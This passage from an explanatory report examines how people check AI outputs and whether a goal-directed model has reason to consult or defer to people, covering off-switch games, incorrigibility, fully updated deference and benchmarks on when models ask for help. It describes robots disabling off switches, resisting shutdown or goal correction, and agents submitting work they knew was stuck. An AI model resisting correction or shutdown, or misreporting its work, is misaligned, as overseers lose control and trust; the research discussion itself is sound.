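A system can also have people and a model answer separately, then choose between their answers. Shi and colleagues tried three main rules for choosing. The first takes the more confident answer, the second takes the people's answer when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, and the third uses both confidence scores to predict which answer is right. They tested the rules in 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below using only the people's answers or only the model's, whichever did better overall.

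The rules failed mainly because confidence was a poor guide to errors. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, and Gemini's was 68% of the time. Agreement among the three human raters was a worse guide, at 64%. Errors that a model repeats were a problem here too. One rule treated Sonnet as fully confident when it gave the same answer five times out of five, and kept that answer. On unsafe robot tasks, this excluded 39 correct human refusals. Another rule learned to choose Gemini's answer every time, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

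The three rules for routing between people and models did better on search questions, the ones closest to hallucination, than they did on average. On the 240 search questions held back for testing, Sonnet alone got 81.2% right and people alone got 80.4%. The rules raised accuracy to between 85% and 86.2%, and the best closed half the gap between Sonnet and the 91.2% that a perfect selector would have reached. With Gemini, which got 89.2% right without help, the best rule added only 0.4 points. Routing can therefore work on factual questions, but the gain depends heavily on the model.

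### Explanations that persuade

Sonnet gave reasons for its suggestions, and an older experiment tested how such reasons affect people checking facts. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether each of 20 claims was true. Half the claims were true, and all were written to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation based on those passages, both of these, or a pair of ChatGPT arguments, one for and one against the claim.

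| People's accuracy, % | Claims where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Claims where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |

Across all claims, people with explanations scored 74% and people with passages 73%, against 59% for people with neither. People also worked much faster with explanations, taking about one minute per claim instead of the two and a half they took with passages. But the explanations were right on 78% of the claims, so people would have scored higher by accepting every explanation. When an explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who saw only the claim.

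People who saw both the explanation and the passages did not reach the accuracy of people who saw only the passages. Showing people arguments for both sides made them more sceptical of wrong explanations, but it lowered their accuracy by 14 points on claims where a single explanation would have been right. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a falsehood. When told to defend the claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers by number of wins, it stated that ranking as fact, although he ranks fifth.

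Reading explanations is faster than reading passages, and if the rates in the table held for more accurate models, it would also lead to better overall judgements whenever more than about 70% of the explanations were right. If 95% were right, people reading explanations would judge correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for people reading passages. But they would still be a worse check on the model, accepting 65% of its errors compared with 46% for people reading passages.

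The groups had only 16 people each, and the explanations came from GPT-3.5, which often contradicted itself. People who recognized a wrong explanation most often did so because its reasoning didn't match its verdict. Newer models contradict themselves less, so readers probably have fewer signs that an explanation is wrong.

Interfaces can help when they make checking easier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI advice and found that links to sources and visible inconsistencies tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase it. General warnings did little. In one study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, though few studies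 have tried them. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

### The cost of staying alert

Even a skilled reviewer has to keep looking, and each error takes longer to find as errors become rarer. HalluHard's human checkers took about five minutes per claim. At that pace, a reviewer finds an error about every 50 minutes if one claim in ten is false. If one in a hundred is false, each error takes more than eight hours to find, and the reviewer spends nearly all of that time confirming true claims.

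An employer who wants careful review has to make that time worthwhile. Suppose reading an answer carefully costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort, and a careful reviewer finds 80% of the errors. If the employer pays a bonus for each error found, the bonus must be at least $2/(0.8 × e) for careful reading to pay:

- $25 when 10% of answers are wrong
- $250 when 1% are wrong
- $2,500 when 0.1% are wrong

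A flat fee avoids these sums but gives the reviewer no reason to read, since someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time when 1% of the outputs contain errors.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their work, an employer may rationally drop human review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people attentive. Their argument is about economic incentives, and professional pride or fear of disgrace could keep some reviewers careful without a bonus. But pride may not be enough. According to a March 2026 paper cited in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), service workers skipped checking AI-written content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

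Bastani and Cachon's findings favour systems with predictable weak spots, because reviewers can then concentrate on those. The cultural questions in Shi and colleagues' data contain an example. Each question came with several proposed answers, and the judge had to mark each one true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, people were right in 20 and Sonnet in 133. Sending only the first group to people would have captured most of their corrections and avoided most of their mistakes. (The researchers found this pattern afterwards, and it depends on the fact that nearly all of these questions had exactly one true answer.)

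An employer could also plant known errors among the answers, so that reviewers see an error in one of every twenty answers instead of one of every two hundred, which would give them a reason to look. Planted errors would help less if they are easier to spot than real ones, as they were for the models in Tsui's tests of self-correction.

The problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out long tasks and ask the user to approve steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

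Relying on AI for a long time may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs. Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI agents, and that careless approvals could be used as human feedback in training. Their position paper draws on earlier studies, some based on users' self-reports, so its evidence that the risk exists is stronger than its evidence of how large the risk is. They recommend pausing before important decisions, rotating reviewers before they tire, and having reviewers practice regularly to maintain their skills.

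### Invented cases in court filings

Courts provide the best-documented real-world example, because lawyers are responsible for what they cite in the filings they sign, and judges explain publicly what went wrong. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a Manhattan judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

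Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, the main count of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, the latter according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly figures for 2026 are falling, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the unfinished fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

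Some of that fall may only reflect the delay in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. So Charlotin must have found about 230 of those after the end of 2025, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

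The counts also don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that the known cases are a tiny part of all litigation and would probably remain so if the undetected ones were added. Charlotin agrees that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If decisions really are falling while use rises, the number of invented cases that courts notice per AI-assisted filing has fallen even more.

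But the errors that remain may be harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, observed that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. These resemble the most common failure in HalluHard, which is citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to check what it held. A falling count could mean that models have improved or that courts are missing more of the errors.

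The counts also do not show who checks least. Most of the decisions on Charlotin's list involve people representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of its 100 entries, some of them only suspected cases, to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers and their firms. Lee warns that these shares are not error rates, which would require knowing how many people in each group used AI.

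The cases establish that people fail at a check they are able to make. Anyone can look up a citation in court records, and the nonprofit Free Law Project, which published Hicks's guide, offers free tools for doing so. Reminders don't always help. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that one filing cited an invented case, promised that it wouldn't happen again, and cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. In each case, the person who signed the filing missed the error and someone else caught it, often a judge or an opponent with a reason to look.

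## Whether a model that wants to be right has reason to consult people

The lawyers who filed invented cases could have checked them but evidently had too little reason to. If an AI system pursued goals of its own, would it have a reason to put its claims before a person when nobody forced it to? Such a reason would be instrumental, meaning that asking serves a further goal, as checking a timetable helps a traveller catch a train. Saying that a system "wants" something or has "goals" means here only that it picks the actions it predicts will bring about a certain result, whether or not it feels anything.

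### The argument, premise by premise

The case for consulting people rests on four premises, the last of which usually goes unstated:

1. The model has goals that false beliefs would damage.
2. It can't find all of its errors from within.
3. People can find some of the errors it misses.
4. Asking them costs less than the errors would.

If all four hold, the model has an instrumental reason to seek people's judgement.

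The first premise holds for most goals that involve the outside world. A system that plans deliveries, for example, does worse if it has the wrong closing time for a depot. The premise fails when the system's goal is approval. If the raters can't tell whether a station opened in 1868 or 1871, a wrong date doesn't lower the system's rating, and the system has no reason to look for a better-informed reader.

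The second premise has support because when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, comparing its answers detects the error no better than chance. The third fits Shi and colleagues' finding that people working alone were right on some difficult items that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. But the model was more often right where people were wrong, so a model gains from asking only if it can tell when to accept a person's answer. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the stakes and on how much of a person's time the question takes.

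The blog post *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* gives a popular version of the argument. It proposes that even a very capable system would work from simplified models of the world, and that people's behaviour would expose gaps in them that the system's own synthetic data could not. The post concedes that the argument weakens if the system can simulate people accurately.

A model can also consult people for two other reasons. It may ask out of trained habit, whether or not the answer is useful, because its developers rewarded it for asking. Or it may care about people and ask because they would want a say, even when it already knows the answer. A model that asks only to improve its results should ask more often when it is less sure, when an error would do more harm, and when the person is more reliable, which experiments can test.

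### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a mathematical version of this choice. A robot is considering an action that is worth u to a person. It wants what is best for the person but is unsure of u, which may be negative. It can act at once, which yields u, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

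A robot that doesn't wait has to choose between acting and stopping on the basis of its average estimate, E[u]. Its best choice is worth max(E[u], 0). A rational person who knows u allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. The first theorem in the paper amounts to

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The person can choose separately in each possible case, while the robot has to make one choice for all of them. Suppose the robot assigns an 80% probability to u being 1 and a 20% probability to u being −3. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and waiting is worth 0.8. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. If the robot has no doubt, it gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never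 lowers the expected value of a decision.

The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about u. If the robot treats being switched off as a random event unrelated to u, the expected value of waiting is a weighted average of E[u] and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

It also depends on the person's competence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the game to people who sometimes choose wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

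gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the chance that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply that chance rises with u, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person responds to the action's real value. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. For a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, the first term is tiny, because the car knows what it should do and a toddler would press the off switch for reasons unrelated to the driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that uncertainty is important in a related model, where a robot without it disables its switch when the person is only partly rational.

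### A reviewer who is sometimes wrong

The same reasoning applies to factual claims. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a true claim is worth 1, a false one costs 3 and withholding a claim is worth 0. The model can assert the claim or submit it to a reviewer who errs on 10% of claims, true and false alike, and whose verdict is final. If the model's chance of being right is p, then:

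- asserting is worth p − 3(1 − p)
- consulting is worth 0.9p − 0.1 × 3(1 − p)

At 80% confidence, asserting is worth 0.2 and consulting is worth 0.72 − 0.06, or 0.66.

| Chance that the claim is true | Asserting | Consulting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.20 | −0.06 |
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Consulting a reviewer is the best of the three options when the chance that the claim is true is between 25% and about 96%. Below that range the model should withhold the claim, and above it the model should state the claim without consulting, because the reviewer would block too many true claims to justify catching the few false ones.

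Now suppose the model is overconfident and puts the probability that its claim is true at 99%. It values asserting at 0.96 and consulting at 0.89, so it doesn't ask. If such claims are true 80% of the time, it loses an average of 0.46 per claim by not asking. If they are true only half the time, it loses 1.30. Its own estimate favours asserting by 0.07 in both cases. An overconfident model therefore sees no reason to ask when asking would help most, so the argument works only for a well-calibrated model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

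Real reviewers may err much more than 10% of the time. At the error rates of the participants in Si and colleagues' experiment, and with 80% confidence, consulting is worth 0.31 when the reviewer reads the model's explanation and 0.36 when the reviewer reads Wikipedia passages. Both values are above 0.2, so even these reviewers would be worth asking. The higher value for Wikipedia passages would also give a model that wanted to be right a reason to show reviewers its sources instead of its most persuasive argument.

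The reviewer's time matters too. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which tests when models hand decisions to people, gives a rule for the simplest case, where the person is always right. If an error is R times as bad as using the person's time, the model should hand over the decision whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. That threshold is 75% when an error is four times as bad as asking, and 99% when it is a hundred times as bad.

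### Imperfect people and mistaken models

A model that accepted every human verdict would inherit people's mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved that when a person's orders are imperfect, a robot can do better by treating them as evidence of what the person wants and then acting on its own estimate. The best possible robot follows every order only if the person never errs. For example, a driverless car should let its owner take over in snow but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

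This is an argument against always obeying people, but the robot in the proof still consults them, since it learns from orders that it sometimes disobeys. The difference between obeying and consulting also matters in the reviewer example, where consulting was worth only 0.89 to the model that was 99% sure because the reviewer's verdict was final. If the model could ask and then decide for itself, asking would be worth 0.96, the same as not asking, because it would still be 92% sure after a rejection and would assert the claim anyway. A model that was 80% sure would be only 31% sure after a rejection and would withdraw the claim. Deference, which means letting another party decide whether a claim or action goes ahead, therefore needs a stronger case than asking for advice.

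Milli and colleagues also found that, in simulations, robots were less obedient than they should have been when their model of a person's preferences left out things the person cared about. These robots could do worse than ones that always obeyed. Robots whose model also included irrelevant things erred towards obedience, but still did better than ones that always obeyed. The researchers suggest that a robot should obey at first while testing whether its model can explain the person's orders, and keep obeying if the model can't.

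Sometimes the person lacks information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot with private information may do best by avoiding shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less. If a model has read a scanned register that a reviewer can't open, the model learns little when the reviewer rejects the station's opening date. Giving the reviewer the register would restore much of the value of asking.

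*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove a robot's reason to listen to people. In its example, a robot can take a risky action, worth 2 to people in good conditions and −50 in bad ones, or a safe action worth 1. The two conditions are equally likely. One robot in ten has a sign error, so it values the risky action at 54 in bad conditions instead of −50. This robot values the risky action above the safe one in both conditions, so no human order can change its choice. People lose an average of 2.5 per robot from the resulting accidents, more than the 2 they can gain from a robot at best. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey a shutdown order either.

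The earlier theorems don't cover this robot, since they assume that the truth is among the possibilities it considers. A similar failure can occur with facts. A model whose assumptions rule out 1871 can't learn that date from any reviewer, and a model that wrongly treats the reviewer's answers as random guesses will assign no value to asking.

Carey's partial remedy is to build obedience to the shutdown order into the robot, so that obeying no longer depends on the robot's own calculations. People can then order the safe action and switch off any robot that ignores them, which gives an average result of 0.9. This works only if the robot can't get around the switch. A developer can handle factual checks the same way by having the software send certain claims to a reviewer however confident the model is.

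### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the person knows something that it doesn't. Once the robot has learned everything it can from people, it learns nothing new from their decisions and no longer has that reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the institute raised the problem as an objection to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which produced the off-switch game.

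A robot can lose its reason to consult people before it has finished learning what they want. If it expects to work out their wishes by watching them, it may prefer to stay switched on and act later on what it learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

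One reply is that a robot that has learned people's wishes correctly no longer needs correcting. If its starting assumptions included the truth and it reasoned well, it would be right to go ahead. The danger is a robot that has learned all it can and is still wrong, as in the case Carey described. On this view, the problem lies in the starting assumptions, but it remains unsolved because nobody knows how to specify ones that would reliably lead a machine to what people value.

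The objection is weaker for facts. A model that has learned when a station opened has no reason to ask about it again, but it may still need people to tell it that a depot closed early this morning. It has reason to consult people as long as they know things that it can't find out more easily another way.

### Facts and goals

Asking for a fact helps a model pursue the goals it already has, but accepting a correction of those goals usually doesn't. A system that aims to sell as many tickets as possible benefits from learning the correct timetable, because customers who miss their trains stop buying. If its developers decide that it should sell fewer tickets and give better advice, accepting that change would work against its current goal.

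*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist shutdown or changes to its preferences. Wanting accurate beliefs doesn't remove those incentives. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how an agent that treats its goal as settled can regard human intervention as mere interference, from which it has nothing to learn.

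The off-switch game avoids this conflict by turning a correction of goals into a question of fact. The robot's goal is to do what the person wants, so an order to stop is evidence about that goal. But this works only for the parts of the goal that the robot is unsure of. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has reason to ask people which colour they like but not whether they want paperclips, because it is unsure only about the colour.

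The argument therefore gives a model much stronger reason to ask people for facts than to let them correct its goals. Even with facts, it supports having accurate beliefs more directly than it supports stating them honestly. The ticket seller has a reason to learn that a train is often late, and perhaps also a reason not to mention it. In the reviewer example, the model had a reason to make true statements only because the payoffs rewarded them.

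### Whether current models ask when unsure

Several tests from 2026 measure what models do when they lack information. A model that consults people as a means to being right should ask more when it is less sure and when errors have worse consequences. The tests don't reveal a model's motive, but their results can be compared with this expected behavior.

Searching the web is the easiest way to consult an outside source, and some models are good at judging when to do it. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of questions beyond their knowledge and on only 2 of 200 questions within it. With search, they got 83% of the unfamiliar questions right. But *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models worse at declining questions that have no answer, especially when the results were noisy.

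Models also abstain more when they are less sure. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. The models' confidence in the first round predicted when they abstained in the second. The researchers then altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Boosting its confidence signal made it abstain less often, and suppressing the signal made it abstain more often. The confidence that models state in words is a poorer guide to whether they are right than the probabilities they assign to their answers. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence.

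Higher stakes have had much less effect. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the penalty set. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 99%, but the models still answered almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, all ten models averaged below zero at penalties of 10 or more, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

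When the researchers applied the correct rule to each model's stated confidence, every score improved, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models hadn't used. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The scores stayed negative because the models were also overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%, with a calibration gap of about 50 points.

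These results are compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models follow an instruction to abstain below a stated confidence threshold. In Wang and colleagues' test, the models had to work out the threshold from the penalty. A developer may therefore get more caution by stating the threshold than by describing the stakes.

Agents that take actions are similarly insensitive to consequences. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records, so that the model should carry out one but refuse or ask about the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Models held back about equally often on tasks that would change something, such as sending a payment, and on tasks that only required a report. Seven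 models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask a person for help. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed three to five necessary details from each or made them vague, such as how short a racing team's "quick" pit stop has to be. The agent could ask for any of these details, and software playing the person answered questions that were specific enough. The table shows results for the database tasks, counting a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

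| Database tasks, % | Solved with all details given | Solved when the agent had to ask | Missing details it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 |

The GPT models usually failed as expected from the reviewer example, by acting confidently on a wrong assumption without noticing that anything was missing. Claude, by contrast, acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway in 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures.

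Newer models still have trouble choosing what to ask. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks in which a simulated operator knew facts missing from the records. In one task, a vehicle had to be back by 10:00, which changed the best plan, and another had to be back by 10:40, which sounded just as important but didn't change the plan. When the models had to ask for the missing facts, their first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. GPT-6.1 Sol did best and asked roughly eight questions per task. But the three models that regularly asked questions were only 5 to 12 percentage points more likely to learn a fact that mattered than a similar one that didn't.

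Asking is also less useful when people leave out relevant facts. When 19 volunteers played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan omitted the fact that would have corrected it. Tang and colleagues designed their simulated operator to omit facts in the same way, but its answers were almost always true. Trinh and colleagues' simulated person also gave correct answers, so neither test shows whether models ask more often when the person is more reliable.

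Training can make models ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 32B with 0.3 points for each question about a missing detail, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward for the share of missing details it had uncovered. The model then asked about more of the missing details, wasted fewer questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned more than what to ask about in one field. Because the reward was for the questions and not for solving the task, the model may have learned to ask out of habit rather than as a means to solving the task.

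## Whether that reason would last as models improve

A model that is unsure when a railway station opened may gain by asking a local historian. Some writers go much further, arguing that even systems far more capable than people would keep people around, and leave them able to object, because the systems would still need human correction. If they are right, people would have some protection from a powerful AI even if nobody had managed to give it good values.

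The larger claim adds three empirical assumptions to the case for asking. The first is that people's mistakes stay different enough from the system's that people still catch errors it misses. The second is that no other source of correction takes fewer resources. The third is that the benefit of the corrections outweighs the resources and risks of relying on independent people, including the risk that they use their independence to switch the system off. Each assumption could hold for today's models and fail for later ones.

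### The case for lasting dependence

The simplest version is that AI systems need people to keep them running. *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people supply the electricity and hardware these systems run on, so a system that wiped out humanity would also destroy itself. The same writer's *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* imagines an AI whose only goal is to learn and grow. The AI would have to survive to keep learning, so it would protect whatever it depends on. The essay includes people in this because they maintain the machinery and provide feedback, diversity and new ideas. It compares this to farming, in which people breed and feed the animals they eat instead of hunting them to extinction.

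AIs do need electricity, but that is a reason to keep engineers rather than reviewers, and it may be temporary. In the discussion under the first essay, its author accepted that AIs will one day no longer need humans, much as a child becomes independent of its parents, but expected robotics to take far longer than software. One reply noted that Uber tried to develop driverless cars even though it depended on human drivers. The author hoped that AIs would be compassionate once they no longer needed humans, which is a different argument from the claim that they will need us.

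The blog post *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* treats people's behaviour as a test of a system's models, and its argument doesn't depend on robots performing poorly. It also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once someone optimises hard for it. If a system were checked only against its own internal measures, its models could become inaccurate without the system detecting it. People have aims of their own, so they would keep producing results that don't fit those measures.

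This is a better argument, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Surprising behaviour mostly exposes errors in the system's understanding of people. For example, a passenger who takes an unexpected train reveals nothing about when the station opened. A system can also learn from people by watching them, without letting them check its claims or overrule its plans.

### When models train on their own output

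Research on model collapse gives the idea of an outside anchor some experimental support. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training each generation of models on text from the previous one. Rare material disappears first. Suppose one training statement in 1,000 is about a particular small station, and each new generation trains on 1,000 statements drawn from the previous model. The chance that none of them mentions the station is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A model whose training data never mentions the station can't pass it on, so the loss is permanent. In the simplest mathematical case, the models eventually produce only one statement, over and over.

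The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia text. When they kept none of the original text after the first generation, later models became clearly worse at predicting real text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original, the decline was minor.

Keeping all the original data works better still. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to everything collected so far. They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. Every round adds the same amount of error if the data is replaced, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the error added in round i is proportional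 to 1/i², and the total stays bounded because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65.

Even with accumulation, models tested on pictures of faces kept broad features but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing in real data doesn't cure the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some count any loss compared with training on real data, while others require errors to grow without limit, so a model that gets somewhat worse and then stays at that level has collapsed under some definitions but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic forecasts unrealistic because they assume that developers throw away their real data, but they take the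 loss of rare material seriously. That is the loss that matters for hallucination, because models already invent most when dealing with obscure facts.

This evidence shows that a system needs information it did not generate, not that it needs living people. An archive can provide that information for anything recorded before the archive closed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that served as original data in the language experiment.

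A continuing check can also prevent collapse, and it need not be human either. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a verifier accept or reject a model's output before the model trained on it again. Their image model was first trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining it drew clear digits, while a version retrained without the filter deteriorated badly. The verifier in their theory can be "a human or a better model".

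Their theory also predicts that, over many rounds, the model converges on what the verifier believes, and that a stricter verifier changes only how fast it gets there. A verifier who is sure that the station opened in 1868 would eventually produce a model that confidently gives the same date. Early gains can therefore reverse if the verifier is biased. This weakens the claim that very capable systems would need people, because a model that already knew more than its human verifiers about some subject would lose accuracy by training on their judgments. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) proposes anchoring the model to verified real-world outcomes instead, but acknowledges that a flawed verifier of any kind only changes the point to which the model collapses.

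### How different people's errors would have to be

Shi and colleagues found that a model's errors currently overlap less with people's than with another model's. But as models improve, a person's view is no longer worth having just because that person makes different errors.

Suppose a model and a person each estimate a quantity, such as next year's passenger numbers, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The model can average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more accurate one. Standard statistics shows that the person's estimate deserves a positive weight only if

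correlation of the errors < model's typical error / person's typical error.

| Person's typical error | Correlation must be below | Cut in mean squared error if the errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2 times the model's | 0.5 | 20% |
| 10 times the model's | 0.1 | 1% |

The last column is the best case among positive correlations. With a correlation of 0.3 and a person whose errors are twice as large, the cut is only about 4%. (The correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured between people and a model describes right and wrong answers, so it can't be put straight into this formula.)

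Results from forecasting are similar. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the errors of a person and a model under which the two together beat either alone. It finds that current models don't naturally meet these conditions on several forecasting benchmarks, and that prompting models to make different errors had little effect.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises experiments on people working with AI. When the person was the stronger partner, the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was stronger, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One reason is that people copy the AI's mistakes. In one of the experiments, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms.

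*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result from theory. In its model, bypassing the person is better once the AI's capability passes a certain level, and that level is lower the more knowledge the person and the AI share.

These results are averages, and the strongest argument for consulting people comes from exceptions, such as a depot worker who forecasts badly but saw the gates locked this morning. A system that could tell when someone had such knowledge would gain by asking, even if it ignored people on everything else. We don't know how often such cases would arise for a much more capable system. Shi and colleagues say that their experiments don't establish how people and superhuman systems would complement each other. They suggest that as the gap grows, people may need AI-generated evidence, tests or small checkable subtasks to assess answers they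 couldn't have produced. People would then be able to check the system partly because it helped them, and that extra effort would also have to be worthwhile for the system.

### Cheaper ways to find an error

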